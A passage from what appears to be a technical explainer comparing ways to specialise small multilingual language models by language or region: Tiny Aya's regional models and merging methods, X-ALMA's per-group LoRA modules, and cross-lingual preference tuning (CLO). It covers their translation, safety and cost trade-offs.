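| English | 13.8 | 18.1 | 46.2 | 17.0 |
| Other European languages | 38.9 | 51.1 | 3.9 | 47.9 |
| West Asian languages and Urdu | 8.9 | 11.7 | 4.5 | 10.9 |
| Other South Asian languages | 9.1 | 0.3 | 30.7 | 0.3 |
| Asia-Pacific languages | 15.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 19.2 |
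| African languages | 10.0 | 13.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Computer code | 3.5 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 4.3 |

The global mixture is fairly even across languages. French makes up 1.8% and Wolof 1.0%, although the web has far more French than Wolof. English has a larger share because some of the source data exists only in English.

Few languages have that much tuning data, so the team made most of it:

1. Two translation models translated a sample into each language, and automatic quality scores decided which one to use for that language.
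2. For some conversational prompts, a language model rewrote the translation to sound more natural, to refer to local things or to be harder.
3. For some of the datasets, three large models (Gemma 3 27B, Command A and DeepSeek-V3) each answered the prompt in the target language. Command A then combined the best parts into one answer.

The second step addresses the missing local content that Chen and colleagues found more harmful than translation errors. With the third, no single teacher has to be good at every language, but everything still passes through Command A, so if its Igbo is odd, the combined answers may be odd too.

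The team gave Tiny Aya's global model only a short round of preference tuning, to teach it its name and its list of languages while keeping it safe. They kept the round short to avoid overwriting earlier skills, so Tiny Aya is mainly evidence about instruction tuning.

In each regional mixture, English, code and every focus language have a larger share than in the global mixture, by about the same factor, which is 1.3 for Earth, 3.3 for Fire and 1.2 for Water. For example, Swahili rises from 1.0% to 1.3% in Earth, and Hindi from 1.7% to 5.8% in Fire. We would expect this if the regional mixtures keep the same examples and drop most of the other languages. If so, the global model is trained on as much Hindi as Fire is, and any advantage Fire has in Hindi comes from something other than extra Hindi data.

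### Averaging two models

Regional tuning had a cost, as it could make the models less consistent at following instructions and less safe. Salamanca and colleagues therefore merged each regional model with the global one. In its simplest form, merging takes a weighted average of every parameter:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = w\,\theta_{\text{regional}} + (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{global}}$$

If a parameter is 0.70 in the regional model and 0.50 in the global one, a weight of $w = 0.6$ on the regional model gives 0.62. Merging requires no further training, and the merged model is no larger than either original. Both models must have the same architecture, and they normally have to start from the same pretrained model for the merged model to work.

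Merging can fail because a network's output is not a simple sum of its parameters. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by $a$ and then by $b$. Both $(a,b) = (2,2)$ and $(a,b) = (-2,-2)$ multiply the input by 4, but their average is $(0,0)$, which turns every input into 0. Two models tuned from the same starting point usually stay close enough to avoid this. With $(2.2, 1.9)$ and $(1.9, 2.2)$, both models multiply by 4.18 and their average multiplies by about 4.20. The risk grows as the two models train separately for longer.

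Averaging can also dilute what each model learned. If training improved the regional model's Hausa by changing a parameter that stayed the same in the global model, an equal-weight average keeps only half of that change. If training moved the global model's parameter equally far in the opposite direction, the two changes cancel out. Languages can therefore still conflict when the models are averaged, even if the models were trained separately.

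The team tried two alternatives to the plain average. Slerp follows an arc between the two sets of parameters, so the result doesn't shrink when they point in different directions. TIES drops small changes and, where a parameter rose in some models and fell in others, keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. For each region, the team tried all three methods with several weights, then chose the merged model that did best on development tests in the region's languages without becoming less safe.

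### What the regional models gained and lost

The table compares each merged model with the global one when translating from English. The scores are averages calculated from the published results for each language on Flores, a translation benchmark. They use ChrF, which measures the overlap of short character sequences with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Target languages | Global score | Earth | Fire | Water |
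|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 28.2 | +0.9 | −6.1 | −8.3 |
| West Asia | 50.6 | +1.6 | −1.0 | +2.4 |
| South Asia | 40.4 | −3.8 | −0.8 | −3.4 |
| Asia-Pacific | 33.1 | −6.5 | −3.7 | +1.7 |
| Europe | 52.0 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1.2 |

The regional models' gains in translation are mostly real but small. Salamanca and colleagues report that these models beat the global one in every region, by 1.7 points in Africa and 5.5 in South Asia, but their scores for individual languages don't support this. In those scores, Earth leads by 0.9 points in Africa, almost entirely because Hausa rose from 31 to 39. Fire is slightly worse than the global model in South Asia, mainly because Tamil fell from 37 to 30. On a second translation test, WMT24++, Fire is about 1 point ahead in South Asian languages, and Earth is ahead by 4 points in Swahili and 2 in Zulu.

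The losses elsewhere are larger. Earth's mixture contained almost no Lao. Even after merging with the global model, Earth scores 8 in Lao, compared with the global model's 35.

Regional tuning did not consistently help on questions about social norms. The models had to judge whether behaviour in a short story, told in the local language, was acceptable in a given country. Earth scored 66.2% for African countries, above the global model's 64.7%, but Fire scored 67.8% for South Asian countries, below the global model's 69.1%. When the stories were in English, Fire scored 73.4% for South Asian countries and the global model scored 69.0%. Fire may have done better in English because nearly half of its tuning data was in English.

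All three regional models were less safe than the global one on MultiJail, here in ten languages:

| | Safe replies, average | Safe replies, weakest language |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 91.1% | 87.0% |
| Earth | 87.8% | 77.5% |
| Fire | 90.0% | 78.1% |
| Water | 89.7% | 82.9% |

The regional models were even less safe before merging. Salamanca and colleagues found that models were safest in languages where the tuning data included safe example answers, so a developer can't leave Swahili out of a regional mixture and rely on data in the other languages to teach the model to refuse unsafe requests in Swahili. Command A judged these replies and had also helped write the tuning data, so the judge and the models may share some blind spots.

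These results don't isolate the effect of regional tuning. The team compared the regional models before and after merging only on safety, so the translation gains could come from the regional data, from merging, or from choosing the best of several merged candidates. Averaging tuned copies of a model can raise accuracy even when all of them trained on the same data. Translation scores for the unmerged regional models, and for a merge of two global models from separate runs selected from as many candidates in the same way, would separate these explanations. The report also gives no regional scores for open-ended chat or mathematics.

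### A separate module for each language group

X-ALMA, a translation model for 50 languages, keeps the parameters for different languages apart instead of averaging them. Xu and colleagues start with a model based on Llama 2 and add a module for each of eight language groups. The modules use LoRA, so for a weight matrix $W$ and an input $x$ in a language of group $g$, the layer computes

$$y = Wx + B_g A_g x$$

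where $A_g$ and $B_g$ are thin matrices that only group $g$ uses. Each module has about 15% as many parameters as the base model.

Xu and colleagues first train the base on 20 billion tokens of text in all 50 languages, then freeze it. They train each module on 10 billion tokens in its own languages, then on 1.25 billion tokens of sentences paired with their translations, followed by instruction tuning and preference tuning for translation. Once the base is frozen, a Turkish example changes different parameters from a Hindi one, so it can't undo what the Hindi module has learned, but it can't help Hindi either.

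Languages within a group can still interfere with each other. Xu and colleagues wanted to group similar languages but also keep the groups similar in size, so French shares a module with Indonesian, Malagasy, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese, and Finnish shares one with Japanese and Georgian.

X-ALMA's preference tuning also deals with a problem specific to translation. Good and slightly better translations often differ by only a few words, so making the rejected one less likely also makes most of the preferred one less likely. Xu and colleagues multiply the rejected answer's term in the loss by

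$$\tau = \min(e^{\eta z} - 1,\ 1)$$

where $z$ is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token and $\eta$ is a constant. When the model finds the answers equally likely, $\tau$ is 0 and training only promotes the preferred one. When they differ a lot, $\tau$ is 1 and the rejected answer counts in full.

X-ALMA beat Aya 101 and Aya 23 in every translation direction on two benchmarks, according to COMET-22, an automatic measure of translation quality. This is a strong result for the whole recipe, but it provides little evidence about what X-ALMA's eight modules contributed. The Aya models are general assistants, while X-ALMA trained on billions of extra tokens for translation alone. A fair test would compare the eight modules with one shared module that has the same training data and as many parameters as all eight combined.

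### Teaching a model to keep two languages apart

Developers who need only one extra language have a cheaper option. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models*, start with English instructions and answers and machine-translate them into the target language. They then treat the two versions of each answer as a preference pair. For the coffee question in Swahili, the Swahili answer is the preferred one and the English answer the rejected one. For the same question in English, the order is reversed. The loss is

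$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLO}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\lambda)\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{en}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\ell}\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary instruction-tuning loss on the target-language answers only. The other two terms are DPO losses for the English and target-language prompts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Training updates only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

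Lee and colleagues tested Cross-Lingual Optimization (CLO) on five models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, using 6,400 examples in English and 6,400 in one of six other languages. CLO beat ordinary instruction tuning on the same data for every combination of model and language, with GPT-4o as the judge. With Llama 3 8B, it won 83.0% of comparisons in Swahili and 64.0% in Yoruba.

In its best-known result, CLO with 3,200 examples per language beat ordinary tuning with 6,400. The abstract describes this as a result for "low-resource languages", but Swahili was the only such language in the test of data size. For Swahili, CLO needed 1,600 examples to match ordinary tuning on Llama 2 7B and 400 on Llama 3 8B.

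Much of the gain may come from answering in the right language. The preference pairs train the model to do this, and the judge was instructed to take it into account. On a multiple-choice reading test, where the model doesn't have to write anything, CLO raised Llama 3's Swahili accuracy only from 42.0% to 42.6%. Korean accuracy rose from 46.7% to 57.7%, so CLO can do more than fix the language of the reply, perhaps when the model already knows the language fairly well.

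The baselines also provide new evidence of interference. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, Llama 3 scored 49.1% in English after tuning on English alone. Adding Swahili data lowered this to 44.5%, while adding Chinese raised it to 53.0%. The English examples were the same each time, so the drop can't be explained by Swahili data displacing English data. Tuning on English and Swahili with CLO gave an English score of 55.8%. These are single runs, and some results are erratic, such as Mistral 7B's fall from 50.7% to 34.1% when Lee and colleagues added Korean.

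Updating only the attention layers also lowers quality in low-resource languages. Against a version of Llama 2 with all parameters updated, the attention-only version won 29.7% of comparisons in Swahili, though it was competitive in Chinese and Korean.

### What each option costs

| Option | Storage | Routing | Data | Conversations in several languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all languages | One model | None | Examples in every language | One model handles everything |
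| One model for fewer languages | One model | None | Examples in fewer languages | Works only for the languages it covers |
| Global and regional models (Tiny Aya) | Four models | By region | As for one model, plus tests for each region | May need two regional models, or the global one |
| Language modules (X-ALMA) | About 2.2 times the base model | By language | Billions of tokens of text per group | May need two modules |
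| CLO | One model per added language | By language | English examples and a translation model | Training discourages switching languages |

Modules take the least space when a developer stores many specialised versions. A base model with eight modules, each 15% of its size, takes up 2.2 times the space of the base model alone, while eight complete models would take up eight times as much. A device that serves a single group needs only the base and one module. The developer can also add $B_gA_g$ to $W$ permanently, which gives an ordinary model with no extra parameters. Unlike averaging two models, this does not change how the module behaves.

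Storage is hardly a problem for a model as small as Tiny Aya. Compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, one model takes up 2.14 GB and runs on a recent phone, so a user in Nairobi could install only the Earth model. Compression lowers the quality of open-ended answers by 1.4 points on average, with larger losses in languages that have less text on the web.

Training four models instead of one is also practical at this size, since each took less than a day on 16 GPUs, or at most 384 GPU-hours. CLO takes about as long as ordinary tuning but needs up to 55% more memory. A larger drawback is that Lee and colleagues adapt a model to one language at a time, so covering 70 languages would mean keeping dozens of models or extending the method in a way they have not tested.

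Routing mistakes can easily cancel the benefit of specialisation. On Flores, Earth scores 0.9 points higher than the global model in African languages, but Water scores 8.3 points lower. If more than about one in ten requests in these languages go to Water instead of Earth, using the global model for all of them would give a higher average score. In Asia-Pacific languages, Water scores 1.7 points higher than the global model and Earth 6.5 points lower, so the limit is about one in five misrouted requests.

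Some languages also don't clearly belong to any module group. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), a study of translation in emergencies, the researchers had to assign languages that X-ALMA doesn't support to the nearest group. A single multilingual model may also do badly in such languages, but developers don't have to choose a group for them.

Mixed-language conversations are the hardest case for specialised models. X-ALMA includes English in every group, so a message in Hindi and English needs only one module, but a message in Hindi and Turkish would need two. Tiny Aya has separate specialised models for Hindi (Fire) and Swahili (Earth), so neither is specialised for a family that writes in both. CLO could cause a different problem, because its training pairs always reward a reply in the language of the prompt, even though someone might ask in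 Swahili for a letter in English. Neither Tiny Aya's benchmarks nor those that Lee and colleagues used include conversations that switch languages, so the size of these losses is unknown.
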